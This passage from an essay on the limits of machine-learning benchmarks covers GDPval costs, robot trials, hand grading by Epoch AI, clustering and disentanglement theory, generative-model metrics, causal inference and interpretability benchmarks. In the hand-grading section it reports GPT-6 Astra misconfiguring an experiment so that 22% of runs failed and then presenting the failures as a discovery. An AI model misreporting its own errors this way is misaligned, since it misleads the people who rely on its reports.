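GDPval, a benchmark made by OpenAI, gives an idea of the cost. It consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the experts who wrote them had 14 years of experience on average. OpenAI has not published the bill, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) includes a rough estimate. An expert needs about seven hours per task, and at $75 an hour the human answers alone come to

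1,320 × 7 × $75 = $693,000.

This estimate leaves out task design, several rounds of expert review and project management, which probably bring the total into the millions. The hourly wage is a guess, but even at half that wage, the human answers would cost too much for most university budgets.

Such an expensive test may also not stay useful for long. Models reached the level of the human experts on GDPval shortly after its release. A short useful life reduces b in the formula above, because each group can use the benchmark for only a few projects before models saturate it.

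Money helps less with languages that have few speakers, because there may be hardly anyone to hire. In 2022 Meta extended its translation benchmark FLORES to about 200 languages. Professional translators translated the same 3,001 sentences into each language, and other people checked the translations. This took about four months per language on average, and much longer for the slowest. Meta could pay for this work, but a university group that wanted a test for a single language would still need a translator and an independent reviewer, and some languages have very few of either.

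The incentive is weaker too, because few groups work on any one small language. With the figures in the invented example, a benchmark that only ten groups use would save 5 person-months and take 12, so by that count it isn't worth building. But the count includes only researchers' time and leaves out speakers of the language, who would gain most from better software in it.

### Robot trials

Robot trials are harder to reproduce across laboratories than a set of test questions. Suppose two laboratories use the same model of robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. In one, the light comes from a different side, the gripper is more worn, and the cup starts a few centimetres further left. If one laboratory reports 70% success and the other 60%, the difference may have nothing to do with the software. Simulated trials can be identical everywhere, but success in a simulator doesn't guarantee success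 with a real cup.

Testing all robot control programs in one lab makes that lab a bottleneck. RoboArena, a network of seven academic institutions that began in 2025, instead spreads the tests across its members. They all use the same robot set-up, called DROID, but choose their own tasks and surroundings. In each trial, an evaluator runs two programs on the same task, one after the other, without knowing which is which, and records which did better. A statistical model then combines the results into one ranking. The first round had more than 600 such comparisons between seven programs.

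The conditions still differ from one laboratory to the next, but they are nearly the same for the two programs in a comparison, much as when two language models answer the same questions. However, the method takes a lot of labour. If each run takes five minutes, 600 comparisons of two runs each require 100 hours of robot time with a person standing by, and adding a new program to the ranking requires more trials. A buyer also can't use the results to tell how a program would do on another kind of robot.

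### Work that depends on other people

Most jobs involve other people, who are even harder to reproduce in a benchmark than a robot's surroundings. After a merger, for example, someone in human resources may have to work out the official start date for a group of employees. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are scattered across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and several former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some are confidential.

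Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Harder Than the Task*. To find out how many benchmarks test such conditions, they collected 522 prominent ones from two public indices, papers that major conferences had singled out since 2023, and the documents that five large AI developers publish with their main models. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, check the paper on each benchmark for six conditions of work in organisations and support every positive answer with a quotation.

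For 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%), the authors claim to include at least one of the six conditions:

| Condition | Benchmarks that claim to include it |
|---|---|
| Information is scattered, contradictory or unwritten | 66 |
| Circumstances change during the task | 45 |
| People have different goals, or face rewards and penalties | 44 |
| Timing matters, as with deadlines or waiting for replies | 34 |
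| Someone else has the right to decide or approve | 27 |
| The task depends on other people's tasks | 19 |

About half of the 118 include only one condition, usually in a simple form. Where authority matters, the model most often has to follow a written policy. Where information is a problem, the model most often has to reconcile contradictory documents it already has. A colleague knows something the model needs to find out in only 4 of the 66 cases.

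Benchmark authors know about these conditions, and in 60% of cases they mention at least one in the paper, if only as a limitation. Barres and colleagues think authors leave them out of their benchmarks partly because a test is harder to make reliable and fair when other people can change the situation. For example, if a manager answers one model's question immediately but keeps the next model waiting, the two models have taken different tests. A fixed script would treat both models alike, but real managers don't follow one. The usual compromise is to have a language model play the other people, though nobody has yet settled whether it behaves enough like them.

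τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared models that carried out a task alone with models that had to guide a simulated customer through part of it. Success fell substantially in the second version, and the comparison let the designers attribute the drop to the need to work with someone else.

Many of the 522 benchmarks test things like mathematics, where nobody would expect a manager to be involved, so a benchmark outside the 23% is not necessarily defective. Claude also read what authors wrote about their benchmarks and didn't examine the tasks, so it will have missed any condition that a paper doesn't describe. Two of the paper's four authors, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, work for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in AI evaluation. Mercor (2026) describes a system for testing companies' AI agents in mock copies of the software they will use. A finding that the best-known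 tests miss much of what matters in companies suits that commercial interest. The paper discloses that Barres is also the first author of τ²-bench.

A review from outside Mercor has similar findings. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three benchmarks based on paid work, including GDPval. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but found the tasks too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole job.

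Researchers do build such tests, but few of them become prominent. Barres and colleagues applied the same procedure to 523 conference papers about benchmarks set in organisations or based on games, and 77% included at least one of the six conditions. Such tests made up only 1 of 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023, but 42 of 129 published in 2026, although part of the increase comes from a change in what the indices track.

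### Grading by hand

Evaluators who need an answer now can't wait for a benchmark. Epoch AI has instead given models tasks from its own staff's work and judged the results as it would an employee's.

In February 2026, researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his own job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI system to do it. None of the attempts succeeded. Claude wrote a newsletter article that looked acceptable at first, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start from scratch. ChatGPT copied an article into the newsletter's publishing software but made up the footnotes.

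Benchmark designers want to run their tests often and score them automatically, which restricts them to tidy tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Ho chose an informal approach to give up some rigour in return for tasks that people really do.

A larger version followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. Graders then checked the work against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met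 65% of these expectations on average.

Hand grading caught mistakes that an automatic score could have missed. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other language models but set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report had a conclusion might have given full marks. The graders could also reject a chart for being cluttered, which is hard to write into a scoring rule. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since models may have met the easier expectations first, and an employee who handed in any of this work would have had to redo it.

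*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI's November report on newer models, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

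That contrast is the best argument for grading by hand, but it also shows the method's weakness. Perhaps Fable 5.2 is much better at untidy work and the benchmarks behind the index don't detect this, or perhaps it just suits one research group's taste. If another organisation gave the same two models its own tasks and got a different answer, nobody could tell whether the tasks, the instructions or the graders caused the difference.

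The small number of tasks adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The average gap over 11 tasks then has a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points, so it would have to reach about 13 points to be significant at the 5% level. Many benchmarks have hundreds of questions and can detect much smaller differences.

Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that work. Dropping the task was sensible, but it affects the average. A model with full marks on that task and an average of 65% on 11 others would score 67.9% with it and 65% without it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% in November, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, but that would mean no progress only if the tasks, the list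 of expectations and the strictness of the graders had all stayed the same.

Ho suggested that economists, lawyers and mathematicians try the same thing with three of their own regular tasks. This would be cheap and would show them what AI can do in their jobs, but it would not produce a ranking, because each person would have a different idea of good work. They could get closer to a ranking by using RoboArena's method, in which each person gives the same task to two models and judges the results without knowing which model produced which. If enough people took part and somebody was willing to collect the results, their standards could differ without favouring either model.

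## Mathematical results: goals that no single score can capture

More money and more credit for data work would produce many of the missing benchmarks, but not all. In some areas researchers can't write down a correct answer to score against, either because the question has several reasonable answers or because no dataset could contain the right one. Mathematical proofs exist for some of these problems, but they usually show only that a goal can't be achieved without an added assumption. A field that agrees on the assumption can still have a benchmark.

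### Clustering

Clustering means sorting items into groups of similar items without labelled examples. Shops cluster customers, for instance, and biologists cluster cells. People usually want similar items to share a group and everything within a group to be similar. *Clustering* (2018) points out that these two goals can conflict. In a long row of closely spaced points, every point is close to its neighbours, so all of them belong in one group. But that group contains the two ends of the row, which are far apart.

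In 2002 Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, turned this kind of conflict into a theorem. He treated a clustering method as a function f that takes the distances d between n points and returns a partition Γ, which is a division of the points into non-overlapping clusters. He then listed three conditions that a good method might meet:

- Scale invariance: f(αd) = f(d) for every α > 0. Switching from miles to kilometres should not change the clusters.
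- Richness: for every partition Γ there are some distances d with f(d) = Γ. The method should not exclude any grouping in advance.
- Consistency: suppose that f(d) = Γ, and that new distances d′ are no larger than d within each cluster and no smaller between clusters. Then f(d′) = Γ. Changes that favour the existing clusters should not alter them.

No method meets all three. To see why, take four points A, B, C and D. By richness, one set of distances makes the method return a single cluster, and another makes it return the pairs AB and CD. Suppose it returns a single cluster when all the distances are 1, and the two pairs when the distances A–B and C–D are 1 and the other four are 10.

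Now suppose all distances start at 1, and A–B and C–D then shrink to 0.1. All four points started in the same cluster, so consistency requires the method to still return one cluster. Scale invariance requires the same answer after every distance is multiplied by 10. But A–B and C–D are then 1 and the rest are 10, and the method returns two pairs for those distances, which is a contradiction. Consistency allows enough shrinking and stretching to create the same conflict from any starting distances.

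Meeting two of the conditions is easy. Single linkage, for example, starts with every point in its own cluster and keeps merging the two nearest clusters, measured between their closest points. As Kleinberg shows, the rule for when to stop determines which condition fails:

| When to stop merging | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| At a chosen number of clusters | Richness |
| When the nearest clusters are further apart than a chosen distance | Scale invariance |
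| When they are further apart than a chosen fraction of the largest distance in the data | Consistency |

Most later criticism concerns consistency. Suppose a cluster has 100 points, and someone moves them into two tight groups of 50 without increasing any distance. Consistency requires the method to keep returning one cluster, although most people would now see two. Kleinberg tried letting the method split old clusters after such a change. No method can then meet all the conditions, but some fall short only because they can never return the partition that leaves each point on its own. If the method may either split or merge clusters, all the conditions are compatible.

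Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, require a method to return the same clusters only if the natural number of clusters stays the same. They define this number as the k with the largest ratio OPT₍k−1₎/OPT₍k₎, where OPT₍k₎ is the lowest cost of any clustering into k groups. If the lowest costs for one to four clusters are 100, 90, 30 and 25, the ratios are 1.1, 3 and 1.2, so the natural number is 3. Single linkage meets the revised conditions on any data. The popular k-means method, which minimises the squared distances from points to the centres of their clusters, is guaranteed to meet them only on data with well-separated clusters. The proof assumes that the clusters are of similar size and that every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) extends Kleinberg's impossibility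 result to networks of linked points and also proposes a weaker form of consistency.

### Scoring a clustering

The answer most relevant to benchmarks is Ackerman and Ben-David's *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), which sets conditions for the scores given to clusterings instead of for clustering methods. In its version of consistency, a change that favours a clustering must not lower its score, but another clustering's score may rise more and overtake it. With this version, all three conditions are compatible, and Ackerman and Ben-David give several scores that meet them. They conclude that the impossibility comes largely from Kleinberg's formalism and isn't inherent in clustering.

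A theorem that rules out every method therefore doesn't prevent a benchmark, but the remaining problem is that too many scores are acceptable. Two of Ackerman and Ben-David's scores can disagree even on nine points along a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. One clustering leaves 9 on its own, while another splits the points into 0–3 and 4–9.

The weakest-link score suits chains of points. It divides the longest step needed to get from any point to any other within a cluster by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower is better. Leaving 9 on its own gives 1/2, because the steps are 1 and the gap is 2. The other clustering gives 2/1, because the step from 7 to 9 is inside a cluster and the gap between 3 and 4 is 1.

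Relative margin suits compact clusters. It takes one point from each cluster as a centre and divides every other point's distance to its nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the lowest average ratio that any choice of centres gives, and again lower is better. Leaving 9 on its own gives 0.40, and the split into 0–3 and 4–9 gives 0.36. The two scores therefore rank different splits first, though both scores meet all the conditions.

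Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, found a similar result for methods that return a tree of nested clusters. Such a tree can show both the cluster of 100 points and the two knots of 50 inside it. Uncountably many methods meet the tree versions of Kleinberg's conditions, including a form of single linkage, though the corresponding forms of several other classic methods fail. Any finite group of the methods that meet the conditions will agree on clusters that are far enough apart, but no single method finds all the clusters that the others find, so the conditions don't determine how to cluster points that are less clearly separated.

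Researchers compare clustering methods using one of three kinds of score. Internal scores, such as weakest link, need only the data. *ClusBench* (2026) explains that they favour methods whose goal resembles the score, which doesn't make those methods better. A second kind measures whether the clusters match the class labels in an existing dataset, but classes and clusters may differ. Some people write the digit 7 with a crossbar and others without, so a method that puts these in separate clusters has found a real difference but scores lower for it. The third kind uses artificial data with known groups. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) generated 16,177 such datasets of varying shape, density, size and noise. Their labels are correct by design, but only under the definition of a cluster chosen by whoever wrote the generator.

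von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, in *Clustering* (2012), argue that people should always judge clustering by its use. A shop that clusters its customers to send them different offers can measure sales, which gives it a ground truth of a kind. A biologist looking for new types of cell would need a different test. This seems right to me as a principle for any one user, but it would give the field many small benchmarks and no common one.

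### Separating hidden causes

Clustering may have several equally good answers, whereas the search for disentangled representations has a single right answer that the data don't reveal. Researchers in this area assume that a few independent causes, called factors, generate each picture, such as the position, size and colour of a ball. A network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, called a representation. The representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of the numbers. Researchers hoped to train networks to produce disentangled representations from pictures alone, without labelling the factors.

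Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose there are two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following the standard bell curve. Define two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and also follow the standard bell curve, and z₁ and z₂ can be calculated from them. Drawing z₁ and z₂ and turning them into a picture therefore produces the same pictures, equally often, as drawing u₁ and u₂, converting them to z₁ and z₂, and then making the picture. But a network that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes up u₁ and u₂, and vice versa, so even an infinite number of pictures couldn't show which pair is the real one.

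The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. Every such set has infinitely many alternatives in which each new factor depends on all the old ones. Researchers had known similar results since the 1990s from work on separating mixed signals.

This limits learning but doesn't prevent scoring. Researchers can generate pictures by computer, record the factors, and withhold them until the test. Locatello and colleagues did this with seven datasets. They trained six methods on each dataset, with six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting, and scored the resulting 12,000-plus networks with six published metrics.

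The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, so a comparison of two methods based on a few runs each could easily have favored the worse method.

The team also could not find a reliable way to pick good networks without labels. They tested whether a setting that had scored best in one case would do at least as well as a randomly chosen network in another. It did in 80.7% of trials when only the random seed changed. The rate fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the metric also changed.

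### Metrics that disagree about disentanglement

Five of the six metrics, all but Modularity, tended to rank the networks in a similar order, strongly so on some datasets and only mildly on others. Their scores for individual networks could still differ widely. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), describes two networks that looked about equally disentangled to the eye. On the MIG metric, the first scored 0.66 and the second 0.33, but on DCI Disentanglement, the first scored 0.77 and the second 0.94.

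The two metrics have different definitions of success. MIG, short for mutual information gap, calculates for each factor z

[I(r₁; z) − I(r₂; z)] / H(z)

and then averages over the factors. Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers in the representation that reveal the most about z, I is how much each of them reveals, and H(z) is the total uncertainty about z. The result is high if a single number holds nearly all the information about a factor. DCI Disentanglement instead checks whether each number depends on only one factor. Simple cases with two factors show how far apart the metrics can be:

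| Representation | MIG | DCI Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor has one number of its own | 1 | 1 |
| Each factor has two identical numbers of its own | 0 | 1 |
| A single number encodes both factors | 1 | 0 |

Neither definition is wrong. Someone who wants to adjust colour without affecting size can accept several numbers that encode the same factor, but not one number that encodes several factors, and so would prefer DCI Disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues recommend combining the results the way DCI Disentanglement does, ideally with two different methods of estimating how strongly numbers and factors are related, because the choice of method can also change the ranking.

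*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found a problem with all the metrics it tested. When one factor follows from two others, as a rectangle's area follows from its width and height, a representation can leave it out without losing information. The metrics behaved just as they did when the factors were independent, so their scores did not reflect that no information was missing.

Researchers could avoid the impossibility result by adding information, such as video, in which the factors change gradually from frame to frame, or pairs of pictures that share a factor. But it is unclear how useful a better benchmark would be here, because Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that networks with higher disentanglement scores needed fewer examples to learn a later task. The hope of needing fewer examples had been one of the main reasons for wanting such networks.

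### Generative models

A generative model produces new data, such as pictures or text. Many models also assign a probability p(x) (strictly, a probability density) to any picture x. A natural score is the log-likelihood, the average of log p(x) over real pictures the model was not trained on. A model scores well if it assigns high probability to these pictures. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

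Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2016), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that a model can score well and still produce almost nothing but noise. Take a good model p and a source of noise q. Build a new model that uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%. Its probability for a picture x is 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x). Since q(x) can't be negative,

log(0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)) ≥ log(0.01p(x)) = log p(x) − log 100

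The score therefore falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats, although 99 out of 100 samples are now noise.

A loss of 4.61 nats is tiny for pictures. Even a 32 × 32 pixel picture has 3,072 colour values, and each contributes to the log-likelihood. Authors often report the result in bits per colour value, and on that scale the loss is about 0.002 bits, which may disappear in rounding. A rival model that is worse than p by just 0.1 bits per value scores 213 nats lower per picture. The model that produces 99% noise would therefore score over 200 nats higher than the rival, even if all the rival's pictures looked fine.

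The same arithmetic applies to text. If a language model produced gibberish for 99 passages in 100, its perplexity on 1,000-token passages could rise from 8.00 to at most 8.04. The perplexity gap between FLAP and Wanda in the pruning comparison by Xu and colleagues was about ten times as large as that increase.

Conversely, a model that memorises its training pictures and reproduces them exactly has perfect-looking samples but a terrible log-likelihood, because it gives almost no probability to new pictures.

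Log-likelihood is still a useful metric for compression, because it measures how compactly a model could store new pictures. The model with 99% noise would need at most 6.6 more bits per picture than p, so it is almost as good as p for compression, though it is useless for generating pictures to look at.

Researchers now usually compare image generators by their samples. A common metric is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A network trained on ImageNet turns real and generated pictures into lists of features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of the two sets. With only one feature it would be

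FID = (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the real pictures, and μ′ and σ′ are those for the generated ones. A model that mostly produces noise would do badly. But FID ignores everything except means and spread. If a feature is always either −1 or +1 in real pictures, half the time each, and follows a standard bell curve in generated ones, the distance is 0 even though the two look nothing alike. A model that copies its training pictures would also do well.

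Some public rankings instead ask people which of two pictures made from the same prompt they prefer, much as RoboArena compares robot programs. This measures what the voters like, which may be all an advertiser needs. A hospital that wants artificial scans for training its doctors would care more about whether rare diseases appear as often as they should, which few voters could judge.

### Outcomes that never happened

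To know whether a drug helped a patient, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let Y(1) be the outcome if the patient takes the drug and Y(0) the outcome if not. The individual effect is

τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

and one of the two terms is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Many machine-learning methods try to predict individual effects, but a test set can't contain the correct answers.

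Even a very large randomised trial wouldn't reveal a drug's effect on each patient. Suppose 60% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it. The drug might cure 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it might cure 50% and prevent recovery in another 40% who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities, and everything in between, produce the same trial results. Methods that predicted the first or the second would lead to very different recommendations for individual patients, and the trial couldn't show which method was right.

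Researchers can simulate the outcomes instead. A well-known example is a dataset that Jennifer Hill published in 2011, based on a trial of support for premature babies. It keeps the real characteristics of 747 children but generates both outcomes for each child from a formula, so researchers know every individual effect and can calculate a method's average error. However, the formula is invented. If it makes the effect rise in a straight line with birth weight, methods that assume straight lines will do well even if the effect in real children follows a different pattern.

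The alternative is to use real trials and settle for average effects in groups of similar people. Suppose each patient had a 50% chance of getting the drug. Define Z as 2Y for patients who got it and −2Y for those who did not. For one patient, Z is almost meaningless, but its average over patients with the same characteristics x equals the average effect τ(x) in that group. If a method predicts an effect of τ̂(x), then

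average of (Z − τ̂(x))² = average of (τ(x) − τ̂(x))² + a constant

The constant is the same for every method, so the method with the lowest score on the left is also closest to the true group effects, apart from chance, and finding it doesn't require knowing τ(x).

Chance matters a lot, though, because Z is so noisy. In the example above, count recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0. Suppose one method predicts the correct average effect, 0.1, for every patient, and another predicts no effect. The expected difference between their scores is 0.01, but the difference for a single patient has a standard deviation of about 0.3. A trial would need about 3,400 patients for the expected difference to be significant at the 5% level, and far more patients to distinguish two methods that are both nearly right.

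Researchers can also use a randomised trial to check methods meant for data without randomisation. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a job-training programme. He replaced the trial's control group with people from ordinary surveys, applied standard statistical methods, and compared their estimates with the effect on earnings that the trial had found. Many of the estimates were far off. This approach tests methods against a measured effect, but each trial provides only one average to compare with.

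The gene-perturbation contests have the same limitation. Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell with and without a change to a gene. The organisers compared groups of cells instead and still built a benchmark with a hidden test set.

### Construct validity

In all four areas, researchers can calculate scores, but it is unclear what the scores mean. This is a problem of construct validity, an idea from psychology, where a test made up of number puzzles might be presented as a measure of intelligence. For machine learning, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes construct validity as how well the data and metric represent the task. Benchmark designers often neglect it because there is no simple way to check it.

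Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the psychologists' approach. In their account, validity belongs to the conclusion that someone draws from a score, so one benchmark can support some conclusions and fail to support others. They write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. Their three conditions for estimating a model's error on new data of the same kind are one set of such assumptions. Bolder conclusions need more:

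| Conclusion from a good or bad score | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model would score similarly on other benchmarks | Results hold up across related tasks, data and metrics |
| The model is good (or bad) at the task itself | The problem, data and metric reflect what people mean by the task |
| No model could do much better | The models are varied, the dataset is large, and it includes the relevant information |
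| People should use the model for some purpose | The decision rule reflects real costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and does no wider harm |

They apply this to ImageNet, where the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The competition counted an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses matched the label. A model could therefore be marked correct on a photograph of a miniature schnauzer for guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, while five sensible guesses naming only similar breeds and background objects would count as an error. About 20% of the images also have more than one plausible label. The 3.57% error rate is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of how well a model recognises pictures in general. Model rankings hold up better than error rates, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and an earlier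 study of 16 models found almost the same order on other image tasks.

The other case is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades, and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. These low scores could mean that lives are unpredictable, that the surveys missed something important, or that the sample was too small. Determining which explanation is right requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

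### Impossible, or just not agreed?

A field may lack a good metric because none can exist without some assumption, or because researchers haven't agreed on which assumption to make. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether researchers could build the test if they all accepted one researcher's definition of success.

| Goal | Could they build it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Yes | Agreement on what the clusters are for |
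| Generative models | Yes | Agreement on whether compression, realism or variety matters most |
| Disentanglement | On artificial data, yes; on unlabelled photographs, no | Agreement on a definition, and for photographs also labels or another source of information |
| Individual causal effects | No | One of the two outcomes, for everybody |

Clustering lacks a shared test mostly because researchers haven't agreed on how to score it. People often cite Kleinberg's theorem as proof that clustering can't be properly defined, but the theorem rules out a certain kind of method and still allows scores such as Ackerman and Ben-David's. For generative models, there is no impossibility theorem. Log-likelihood has an exact definition, and the example with 99% noise shows only that it is the wrong metric for judging samples.

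Individual causal effects are at the other extreme, because however much researchers agree, they can't observe what would have happened to the same individual under a different treatment. They can still have a benchmark if they ask instead about average effects in groups, where randomisation justifies the assumption they need. The main obstacle is then the cost of large trials, which is an ordinary practical problem.

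Disentanglement has both problems. The theorem means nobody can confirm the true factors from unlabelled photographs, and MIG and DCI Disentanglement would still conflict even if everyone knew the factors. Researchers who try to explain a network's inner workings are in a similar position, since they seldom know the right explanation in advance.

Where researchers lack only an agreed definition, a conference or funder could pick one. This would make results comparable, but the choice would also help decide which methods score best. On the nine points along a line, choosing weakest link would favour methods that follow chains, while relative margin would favour methods that look for compact groups. An organiser can reduce the problem by publishing several scores side by side and stating which use each suits, as long as nobody averages them into a single ranking.

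## Tests with planted answers: interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers set up the training process but don't choose what the network learns from it, so even they usually can't tell why it gave a particular answer. Researchers study the network's internal activity to find out, but they seldom have a known correct explanation to score theirs against.

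For a long time, interpretability researchers made up a new test for each paper, usually with one or two tasks and one or two models. In 2025, three groups published larger shared benchmarks. Trained networks don't come with a known correct explanation, so researchers either build networks whose mechanism they already know or score an explanation by what it lets people do, such as predict or change the network's behaviour.

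### Circuits and features

A circuit is the part of a network mostly responsible for its performance on a particular task. For example, a good language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers find the parts responsible through activation patching. They run the model on this sentence but replace one part's output with its output for an altered sentence, in which Mary gives the apple. If this makes "John" more likely relative to "Mary", that part matters for the task. To test a whole circuit, researchers replace the outputs of everything outside it in the same way and check whether the model still completes the sentence with "Mary".

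Other researchers look for features, the concepts that a network represents. At each word, a language model's activity at a given layer is a list of numbers, x, and a single number in it rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that turns x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then uses z to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original. In its basic form, training minimises

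‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. A large sparse autoencoder might have 65,000 features, of which about 100 are active for any one word. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball.

### Planted circuits

*Tracr* (2023) is a program that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers can test a method for finding circuits by running it on the compiled network and checking whether it recovers the code. Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones, though, and Tracr's developers doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way.

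*InterpBench* (2024) is somewhat more realistic. It contains 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a known circuit. The ACDC method tests connections one by one and removes those that make little difference. On these networks, it was much better at finding the true circuits than an older method, and statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.

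The InterpBench networks are tiny, and each runs only one algorithm. The InterpBench paper therefore calls the benchmark a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on large language models. Later results cast doubt on this claim, although it sounds plausible.

Those results come from *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). *MIB* tested circuit-finding methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and on one network with a planted circuit. The tasks were the puzzle about Mary and John, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and school science. The benchmark's two public rankings use a private test set.

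On the planted circuit, the score is the chance that a method rates a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the natural models, where nobody knows the circuit, Mueller and colleagues calculate its faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer for the altered input. N is the intact network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If m is 5 for N, −3 for ∅ and 3 for C, the circuit's faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Repeating this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, gives a curve. The final measure is the area between that curve and a line at 1, and 0 is the best result.

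The last column below averages their results over the 11 combinations of task and natural model on which they ran all four methods:

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Natural models (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| EAP-IG, version applied to inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.39 |

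EAP-IG and information flow routes tied on the planted circuit, but EAP-IG did far better on natural models, where information flow routes did worse than random choice in 3 of the 11 cases. Success on a planted circuit therefore doesn't guarantee success on a natural one. Node attribution patching, which rates whole components instead of connections, did worse than random choice on the planted circuit but clearly better on natural models. This result counts against the worst-case argument, though one planted network is weak evidence.

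The two columns also use different metrics, so the networks may not be the only cause of the disagreement. EAP-IG picks connections by estimating what happens when their activity is replaced, which resembles the scoring on natural models. Information flow routes selects parts whose outputs and inputs are similar. Since nobody knows Llama's true circuit, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from worse circuits and how much from a metric that suits EAP-IG.

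### Finding a variable inside a network

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find where a network stores a quantity. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a 1. Suppose a method identifies certain features as where a model stores the carried digit. Researchers run the model on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and copy the values of those features into a run on 17 + 25. If the method is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

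In the multiple-choice science questions, one of the variables was the position of the right answer in the list. These were the scores, averaged over layers and sets of altered inputs:

| Units in which the method looked for the variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from examples of the variable | 76 | 74 |
| Single entries of x | 63 | 69 |
| Principal components of x | 64 | 72 |
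| Sparse autoencoder features | 54 | 55 |
| All of x at once | 43 | 47 |

The top method had an advantage because it learned its directions specifically for this variable. But the methods in the next three rows all used the same procedure for choosing units, and among these, sparse autoencoder features did worse than the raw entries they were meant to improve on. They also generally failed to beat raw entries on the other tasks.

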